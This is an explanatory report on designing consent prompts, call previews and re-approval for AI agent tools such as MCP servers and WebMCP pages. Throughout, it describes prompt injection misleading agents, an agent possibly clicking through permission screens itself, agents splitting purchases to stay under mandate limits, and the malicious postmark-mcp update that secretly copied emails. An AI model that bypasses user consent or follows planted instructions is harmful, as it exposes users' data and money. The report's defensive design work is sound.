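Extra steps make sense when a decision is rare and a mistake would be hard to undo or would affect other people. Each step should also add something, such as a consequence the user hasn't seen yet or a chance to narrow the grant. The steps should come before the broad option, so that choosing the narrow one is quicker. The prompt for `share_folder` therefore needs a folder list but no password. If the user wants the assistant to share any folder without asking again, a second screen is reasonable.

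Requiring a password that the agent doesn't have would also stop it from clicking through the permission screen by itself, which it might be able to do if it can control the mouse.

A system can also remind users about access they have already granted. macOS 27.3 shows an indicator in the menu bar whenever one app controls another through the override. Early testers complained that they couldn't dismiss it, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026), and one called it "super annoying" for window managers they had already approved. The indicator interrupts users less than a weekly prompt because they don't have to respond to it. But if a window manager keeps it on all day, the user won't notice when an agent turns it on too. Naming the controlling app would make the indicator more useful.

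### What browsers ask of sites and agents

Because WebMCP tools come with the web page, the browser has no natural moment to ask the user for access. Under Chrome's guidance (Google Chrome, 2026), the site marks high-stakes tools so that the agent or browser can ask for confirmation. The agent should assume that a tool changes something unless its description or read-only label clearly states otherwise. It should also confirm actions with the user "as needed" and visit only sites relevant to the task.

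The restriction on sites may protect users more than the confirmations do, because it works even if users read nothing. An agent that can reach only the consultant's booking page can't send the user's details to an unrelated site. Google Chrome also suggests a "critic", a second model that checks each planned call against the user's request and removes personal details the tool doesn't need. Neither of Chrome's two guides suggests what to write in a confirmation.

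The site can also ask its own question while a tool is running, using a function called `requestUserInteraction()`. For example, the site could use it in `bookSlot` to ask, "This slot needs a $20 deposit. Go ahead?" Chrome for Developers, as updated on 1 September 2026, described the function as part of the WebMCP draft, so a site can't count on every agent supporting it. The question also comes after the user has granted access, so it can't replace the first prompt.

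If the site and the agent both ask for permission, the user gets two prompts for one booking. The group that drafts WebMCP discussed this in December 2025, according to minutes that W3C published. A sensible division would have the agent ask whether it may use the tool, and the site ask only about facts that emerge during the call, such as the price.

The group also worried about showing a site's text in a prompt that users trust because it comes from the browser. A malicious page could describe its tool as "Security check. Press Allow to continue." The browser should write the main question itself and put the site's text in a separate box, in quotation marks, under the site's address. It should also cut that text off after a sentence or two so that it can't push the browser's warning off the screen.

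Victor Huang of Microsoft expected the browser to show a permission prompt much like those for other web features, but with more detail about which tools a site was requesting. But he noted that pages register tools dynamically and nobody can check them in advance. Johann Hofmann of Google said the WebMCP specification could require consent, though he didn't think web specifications ever mandated a particular interface. Even a strict standard would therefore probably leave the prompt's wording to each browser.

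ChatGPT's desktop app currently asks users to approve each site as a whole, then asks again before certain actions, such as purchases. This keeps the number of prompts down. But a user who approves the consultant's site does so before knowing which tools its pages will offer, and those tools may later change.

### OAuth screens and browser extensions

A user who connects Harbour will see a second prompt, written by Google. Under OAuth, the standard way for one service to give another access to a user's account, the service that holds the account writes the consent screen. Google describes its broadest Drive permission as "See, edit, create, and delete all of your Google Drive files". Chrome uses similar language for an extension that runs on every website: "Read and change all your data on all websites".

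Both sentences are short and use ordinary verbs to describe the access. But they describe only what the software could do, so a user can't tell what it will do. A spelling checker and a program that records passwords could produce the same warning. Google's sentence also doesn't mention sharing, so a user could read it without realising that the permission lets an agent share a folder with 60 people.

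The Android study is still the closest evidence on whether people understand such wording. Its permission entries were terser than Google's or Chrome's, so the low scores may not apply to theirs. But the study suggests that a resource and a verb aren't enough for most people to work out what might happen to them if they grant a permission.

Chrome lets users limit an extension to particular sites, or to the moments when they click on it. This feature is worth copying, and it is the same idea as Apple's "Choose Folders".

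The client's developer can't rewrite Google's screen but can prepare the user for it. Someone who approves "share folders" and then sees "delete all of your Google Drive files" may panic or conclude that such warnings mean nothing. The sentence about Harbour in the better prompt explains the difference before the user sees Google's screen.

### Putting the labels into the prompt

MCP's machine-readable tool labels, called annotations, could supply some of a prompt's text. But according to Model Context Protocol, in March 2026 no MCP client showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest thing in use was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of users had turned on.

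ChatGPT's desktop app now lists a page's tools, but the user has to open the list from the address bar. Claude uses a tool's "destructive" label to decide whether to ask for confirmation, so the label affects when a prompt appears but not its wording.

A client that turns a tool's labels into warnings must word them carefully. A developer who wants to list `share_folder` in OpenAI's directory must label it destructive, because the notification email can't be recalled. If a client turned that label into "This tool can delete your data", the warning would be false. "This tool can make changes you can't undo" would be accurate but vague, so the client should also use the tool's description to explain the change.

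### Testing a prompt

A developer can test whether a prompt works by asking people to predict what will happen if they grant access. Showing it to five people is enough to find a confusing sentence, but comparing two versions takes more people, each randomly assigned to one version.

Suppose a developer recruits 200 people and shows the poor `share_folder` prompt to 100 of them and the better one to the rest. Everyone considers two requests, in random order:

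- **Harmless:** you want your family's group to see your holiday photos, including any you add later.
- **Harmful:** you want an outside accountant to read one invoice, which is in a folder with your staff's payslips.

People should refuse the second request, and choosing the payslip folder counts as approval. They decide before seeing the questions, so that the questions don't give them hints. Then, with the prompt still in front of them, they answer four questions: "Who will be able to open a file you add next month?", "Will anyone get an email?", "Could Harbour delete your files?" and "Will the people you share with be able to edit them?" The answer to the last question is no, so anyone who says yes to every danger will get it wrong.

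The invented results might be:

| Measure | Poor prompt | Better prompt | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted every effect correctly | 22 of 100 | 61 of 100 | 39 points more (26 to 52) |
| Approved the harmful request | 70 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 18 points fewer (5 to 31) |
| Refused the harmless request | 8 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 6 points more (3 fewer to 15 more) |

The intervals come from a standard formula for the difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ people:

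(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For the harmful request, this gives

0.18 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.52 × 0.48/100) = 0.18 ± 0.13

The better prompt clearly improves understanding and probably prevents some wrongful approvals, though the benefit could be as small as 5 points. With 20 people in each group, the margin of error would have been about 30 points instead of 13, so the same result would have been consistent with no benefit.

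The harmless request matters because a prompt could reduce wrongful approvals just by scaring people into refusing everything. This test doesn't rule that out, because the better prompt might have deterred as many as 15 in every 100 people who had a good reason to share. Reducing the uncertainty in that estimate to 3 percentage points either way would take about 830 people in each group.

More than half of the people who saw the better prompt still approved the harmful request, so the developer should check how many of them understood what it would do. Suppose 24 of the 61 people who predicted every effect approved it (39%), compared with 28 of the 39 who didn't (72%). Understanding seems to help, but the difference may arise because careful people are more likely both to read the prompt and to refuse. The 24 also need a different remedy from the 28. They knew what would happen and approved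 the request anyway, perhaps because the payslips weren't real, so clearer wording won't change their decision.

The developer should also go back to the same people a week later and ask what access they granted. According to Meta's account of the Muse dispute, Aten had granted access but believed he had refused it. A test that ends when the prompt closes could miss that kind of mistake.

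## After access is granted: previewing calls and renewing consent

The first prompt for `share_folder` leaves out the numbers for each call and anything Harbour adds to the tool later. A preview of each call can supply the numbers, and a new request for consent can cover the additions.

### How a preview works

A preview, also called a dry run, computes what a call would do without carrying it out. For example, before the agent shares the earlier folder of 340 files with the group of 60 people, a preview can show that the call would give all 60 people access to those files.

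1. The agent fills in the folder and the address. Harbour's code looks up the files and the group's members but changes nothing. Leaving out the limited-access subfolder and the ten people who can already read the rest, it finds that 50 people would gain access to 300 files.
2. The client shows the user the result: "Let 50 more people read 300 files in this folder? Google will email the group."
3. The user approves, and the client records exactly what they approved, including the folder, the address and the email. If the agent changes any of these, the approval no longer applies.
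4. The client sends the real call.
5. The client tells the user what happened and points out any difference from the preview.

For the last step, the client needs a result it can compare with the preview. MCP lets a developer define the fields of a tool's result, and Model Context Protocol recommends that clients check results against that definition. `share_folder` could return the number of files and people affected instead of a sentence such as "Folder shared". The server still writes the result, so a dishonest one could misreport what the call did.

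*MCP For Humans*, a proposal with a working demonstration, adds previews to MCP. Its file server accepts a `preview` setting with each call. When the setting is on, the `edit_file` tool shows the old and new text side by side without changing the file. If the user approves, the client sends the call again without the setting. The server produces the same comparison for ordinary edits, so the user can also check what the agent changed afterwards.

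A client must confirm that a server supports previews before requesting one. The preview setting is a custom entry in `_meta`, so a server that doesn't recognise it may ignore it and edit the file instead of previewing the change.

A preview can also leak information before the user has agreed to anything, because the server needs the inputs to compute the preview. If those inputs are private, such as the text of a letter, the client should show them to the user before requesting the preview.

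### Tying the approval to the call

*MCP For Humans* doesn't describe a way to check that the second call matches the one the user approved. An agent could get approval for one edit and then send another, perhaps because a web page had misled it. The client can prevent this with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the underlying data changes:

approval = H(tool, version, arguments, preview)

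Just before the real call, the client computes the hash again and goes ahead only if the two match.

Other software already links approvals to actions in similar ways. Terraform, a program for setting up and changing a company's servers, can save a plan of its changes for someone to approve. Cryptocurrency wallets, which hold the keys that authorise transactions, can use "clear signing" to describe a transaction in plain words instead of showing raw data. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the user's authorisation for an agent's purchases in signed documents called mandates.

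| | What the user sees | What the approval covers | What the user might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform plan | What Terraform would create, change or destroy | The saved plan, which Terraform rejects if its own records have changed since | Changes that somebody made outside Terraform |
| Clear signing | Details such as the amount and the recipient | The exact transaction data | Effects that the translation leaves out |
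| AP2 mandate for one purchase | The checkout | That checkout, identified by its hash | Anything the merchant does besides the sale |

With clear signing, a hardware wallet shows a readable translation of the transaction on its own screen, which a website can't alter. A tool preview lacks this protection if the server both computes it and runs the call. But clear signing can still leave out details, just as a tool description can, because somebody has to write the rules for translating each kind of transaction.

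Of the three, AP2 has the strictest rules about agents. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent attackers from planting instructions for a model to follow, so everyone involved must treat the agent as a potential attacker. Before accepting a mandate for one purchase, the merchant must check that its hash matches the latest version of the checkout. If the merchant adds a delivery fee after the user approves, the hashes will differ and the approval won't cover the new total.

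Users can also authorise purchases in advance with an "open" mandate, which sets limits on things such as the amount and the payee. It contains the agent's key, so only that agent can use it to authorise a particular purchase. An open mandate is closer to a grant than to approval of a single call.

An agent with an open mandate could misuse it by making several purchases, each within the limit. AP2 tells agents not to authorise a second purchase under the same mandate until they have a receipt showing that the first was rejected. Payment companies "may" refuse overlapping purchases, but since AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, requiring them to refuse would be safer. Tool developers should also apply their limits to the total across calls. If a user lets an agent share with up to ten people per call, it can reach 60 people in six calls.

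### When something changes after the preview

The user might take ten minutes to read the preview. In that time, a colleague could add a payslip to the folder, or the group's manager could add 20 people to the group. The arguments would still be the same folder and address, but the call would do more than the user approved.

Hashing the arguments alone wouldn't catch this. The client has to request a fresh preview just before the call and compare it with the approved one, which is why the formula above includes the preview. The comparison should cover the list of files and people as well as the totals, since somebody could replace one file with another without changing the totals.

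A short gap remains between the last check and the call. Only the service can close it, by accepting an instruction such as "share this folder only if nothing in it has changed since 2:14 pm". If the service has no such option, the outcome isn't guaranteed to match the preview.

In a busy folder, an exact match might be too strict, because the user would have to approve a new preview every time someone saved a file. Cryptocurrency exchanges have a similar problem with prices that move every few seconds, so a trader can set a minimum they will accept, and the trade fails if the price falls below it. The user of `share_folder` could likewise approve "up to 60 people and 320 files". A count doesn't protect them from sharing the payslip, though, so a limit works better for a folder of holiday photos than for one that might receive confidential papers.

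### When the service offers no dry run

Many services don't offer a way to preview a change. The developer can often estimate the effects by reading the current state, as Harbour's code does when it counts files, but the credential may not allow this. For example, a credential that covers a user's Drive doesn't necessarily let Harbour see who belongs to a group. If it doesn't, the preview should read "Everyone in this group, number unknown".

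Harbour can't preview some effects, such as a company automation copying newly shared folders to an outside contractor. The preview should repeat the unknown entry from the effect list, or the user may assume that only the 50 people are affected.

If the developer can't estimate an action's effects, they may be able to split the action in two. An email tool can save a draft for the user to send, and a shopping tool can fill the cart without ordering. A delay also helps. Railway now waits 48 hours before deleting a volume, which gives the user time to notice a mistake, but only if someone tells them the deletion is pending.

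If a client showed a preview before every call, users would go back to approving prompts without reading them. The client could instead let users choose a threshold when they first grant access, such as "Ask me before sharing with more than ten people", and preview only the calls that exceed it. Other calls would still appear in a log.

### Proposals for checks in MCP

MCP has no standard dry run for tool calls. The tools page of the July 2026 revision describes how to list and call tools, but includes no step for previewing a call.

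The closest proposal is SEP-1862, which would add a `tools/resolve` request to get the labels for a particular call before the tool runs. According to Model Context Protocol, the ordinary labels would describe the worst case, so a client that wouldn't ask the user anyway could skip the request.

Sam Morrow, who wrote the proposal, also hopes it will help with permissions. GitHub's server needs wider access to read a private repository than a public one, but it can't currently request that access only for calls whose arguments require it. Someone who only wants public data may therefore have to grant access to private repositories too. The proposal leaves permissions and cost estimates for later, although the same request could eventually carry them.

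For `share_folder`, `tools/resolve` would make little difference. The four hints have the same values whether the call shares one file or 340, so the user still wouldn't see how many files it would share. The adjusted labels would also come from the same server as the originals, so the client would have no more reason to trust them.

Morrow opened the proposal in November 2025. It gained a sponsor and became a draft on 4 February 2026, and it was still open in March. The July revision's tools page doesn't include it.

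WorkOS describes another draft, SEP-1763, which would add "interceptors" to MCP. It concerns what an agent may do and what evidence remains afterwards. The draft has its own working group, and some production systems already use it.

Developers can build a basic preview without either proposal, because a server can already answer a call by asking for more input. Harbour's code could count the files and people, return the question "This will let 50 more people read 300 files. Continue?", and share the folder only after the client sends the call again with the user's answer. The server can attach data to the question for the client to send back, such as a signed hash of the arguments and counts, and use it to check that nothing has changed. This works only if the server waits for the answer. The trading tool, for example, had no confirmation prompt even though its description promised one.

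### How often registry descriptions change

A preview protects the user during one call. The grant may last for months, and the tool can change in that time.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) measures how quickly the official MCP registry changes. Bharti, an independent researcher who runs a scanner that checks registry descriptions, saved copies of the registry every few hours. The study uses 120 of these copies, which cover 19,099 servers over 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026. It compares hashes of each server's description and of its whole entry.

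| Time since first copy | Description changed | Any part of the entry changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3.32% | 11.9% |
| 60 days | 5.52% | 16.3% |
| 89 days | 6.85% | 19.1% |

The 30-day figures are the most reliable because the study was long enough to measure several separate 30-day periods but only one 89-day period.

About 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day. If each change had affected a different server at random, 36% would have changed within 30 days:

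1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 0.358

The measured figure is only a third of that, because the same servers changed repeatedly. Three-quarters of the servers observed for long enough never changed, while the busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes. New servers changed their descriptions most often.

Bharti found that an auditor who rechecked only the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would catch about a fifth of the already listed servers whose descriptions later changed. Most servers had no earlier description change to rank them by, and about half of the later changes came from servers that joined the registry after the ranking.

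Bharti instead recommends rechecking a description as soon as its hash changes, which would mean about 39 rechecks a day across the registry. Periodic checks of every server would catch the rest, and would take about 2,700 checks a day if run weekly or 630 if run monthly. In Bharti's scanner, 747 of 18,543 verdicts (4%) applied to descriptions that publishers had replaced. About half of those verdicts were out of date from the start because the scanner had been reading an old copy of the registry.

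The study covers the registry's description of each server, which can't exceed 100 characters, and not the descriptions of individual tools that the model receives. If the tool descriptions changed at the same rate, a user with ten servers would have about an even chance of at least one change in 89 days. The true rate could be quite different. Servers may also tend to add tools over time. The descriptions of 861 servers included a tool count, and those counts rose 248 times and fell only 17 times. A user who approved a whole server with eight tools might later find that it had 27.

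In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the registry's version history up to August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 36% had changed their description at some point. That is much higher than Bharti's figure, but Kraishan left out servers with a single version and covered up to eleven months. The servers that changed their description make up 15% of all 21,643 servers in the registry.

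Kraishan also found 370 servers that had kept their name while moving to a different host, the machine or service that receives the user's requests. Most of these moves were probably routine, as Kraishan acknowledges. But the protocol doesn't notify clients that already use the server, and the registry doesn't show whether a company changed its hosting provider or an attacker took over. The registry also keeps no history of tool definitions, so nobody can use it to check how a tool's description has changed.

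### The postmark-mcp update

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to it published an MCP server called `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. According to Koi, the security company that reported the problem, the developer had copied Postmark's code from GitHub. The first 15 versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Koi contacted the developer, who didn't reply but deleted the package from npm.

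Postmark confirmed the hidden copies and said it had nothing to do with the package. It had not published an MCP server on npm before the incident, so anyone who installed this one believing it was official had been misled from the start.

The package was newer than the first reports suggested. Koi described how a tool can be legitimate "for months" before turning malicious, but The Hacker News (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. If both dates are right, all 15 harmless versions appeared within about two days. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, had listed the package as malicious by 26 September.

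The damage is also uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that 300 organisations were sending the developer 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It called these figures guesses, and it sells a product that blocks such packages. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, which is consistent with the package being available for little more than a week. Neither source counted how many people used the package to send email.

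The update changed what happened to a user's email without changing how the tool appeared to work. According to Koi, nothing else changed in version 1.0.16, so comparing the tool descriptions from the two versions would have shown no difference. The model would have received the usual confirmation that the email had gone out. A client that kept the user on version 1.0.15 until someone had checked the update would have prevented the leak. Deleting the package from npm didn't remove it from computers that already had it.

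### When to ask again

When the user grants access, the client should save the approved version, the full tool definition, the server's host, the credential's scopes and the effect list, and compare them with the new ones at every update. If the server runs on the user's own machine, the client can keep the old version until someone has checked the new one. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the check shouldn't take weeks.

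The client should ask the user again only if the effect list has grown:

E(new) ⊈ E(approved)

E stands for the set of effects, each with its reach, recipient, cost and duration. The list has grown if the new version

- has an effect that the approved one didn't,
- reaches more kinds of people or sends data to a new recipient,
- costs more, lasts longer or is harder to undo, or
- needs wider access to the user's account.

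Kraishan recommends asking for consent again whenever a server moves to another host. That fits this rule, because a new host may mean a new recipient. A client could make an exception if the new address belongs to the same verified domain, for example if Harbour moves from one part of harbour.example to another.

Sometimes the list grows even though the tool hasn't changed. If a developer discovers that a calendar tool has always emailed guests and adds this to the list, the user should still get a new prompt, because they never had the chance to consider the emails. The prompt should make clear that the effect isn't new, so the user knows earlier calls may have sent emails too.

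The new prompt should show only what has been added and let the user refuse it, for example by keeping the old version. For a remote server, the user usually can't keep the old version, so refusing means switching the tool off.

The rule works only if someone other than the developer checks the effect list. The developer of `postmark-mcp` would have been very unlikely to disclose there that the tool copied every email to them. A reviewer who sent one test email from version 1.0.16 and checked every recipient would have found the extra address.

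### One year of updates to `share_folder`

Suppose the user approved version 1.4, and Harbour releases seven more versions over the next year.

| Version | Change | Ask at every change | Ask when effects grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Corrects a spelling mistake in the description | Yes | No |
| 1.6 | Runs faster | Yes | No |
| 1.7 | Lets the user turn off Google's email | Yes | No |
| 1.8 | Sends folder names to an analytics company | Yes | Yes |
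| 1.9 | Updates an outside library | Yes | No |
| 2.0 | Can let people edit files as well as read them | Yes | Yes |
| 2.1 | Stops sending folder names | Yes | No |

A user asked at every change would see seven prompts a year, five of them with nothing new to decide. With ten similar servers, the user would see 70 prompts a year instead of 20. By the time the prompt for version 1.8 appeared, they would already have approved three harmless updates and might approve this one without reading it.

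A risk of asking only when effects grow is that the user won't see a prompt if the reviewer misses the analytics company in version 1.8. But asking at every change wouldn't help much in that case, because the prompt could show only that the tool had changed. The reviewer should give the most attention to updates such as 1.6 and 1.9, where the developer claims that nothing visible has changed.

After version 2.1, the client should remove the analytics company from the approved list. Otherwise Harbour could start sending folder names again in version 2.2 without a new prompt.

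A client also needs to ignore differences in formatting. Bharti's first count of outdated verdicts was 781, but 34 were false alarms caused by spaces at the start or end of a description. A client that made the same mistake would hold back updates for no reason.

### The same description, different behaviour

A tool can start behaving differently even when its server's version is fixed. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent repeated test requests to 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools stopped giving their original responses, although the researchers had fixed the servers' versions. Three of the seven changed after the same versions were reinstalled. Fixing a server's version doesn't necessarily fix the versions of the outside libraries the server installs, and it can't prevent changes to the online services the server contacts. For example,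 Google's new rules for shared folders changed what a user of `share_folder` could undo, even though Harbour's code stayed the same.

Chen and colleagues propose saving a tool's responses to a set of test inputs when someone first approves it, then repeating a random selection later and comparing the results. They tried this with an agent whose tools were replaced by altered copies with the same descriptions. The checks reduced the tasks affected by bad data from 15 of 16 to nine. The agent completed as many tasks as before, so counting completed tasks would have shown neither the problem nor the improvement.

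Their method compares only what a tool returns. They acknowledge that a tool would pass if it secretly forwarded the user's messages but returned its usual responses. `postmark-mcp` behaved in much this way. A changed response also doesn't prove that the side effects have changed. To check the side effects, a reviewer has to repeat the catalogue tests on a separate account. It makes sense to do this on a regular schedule as well as after updates, because an outside service may change without an update.

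Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* that WebMCP pages can change their tools while the user is still on the page. A browser should therefore compare a tool with the approved version before each call.
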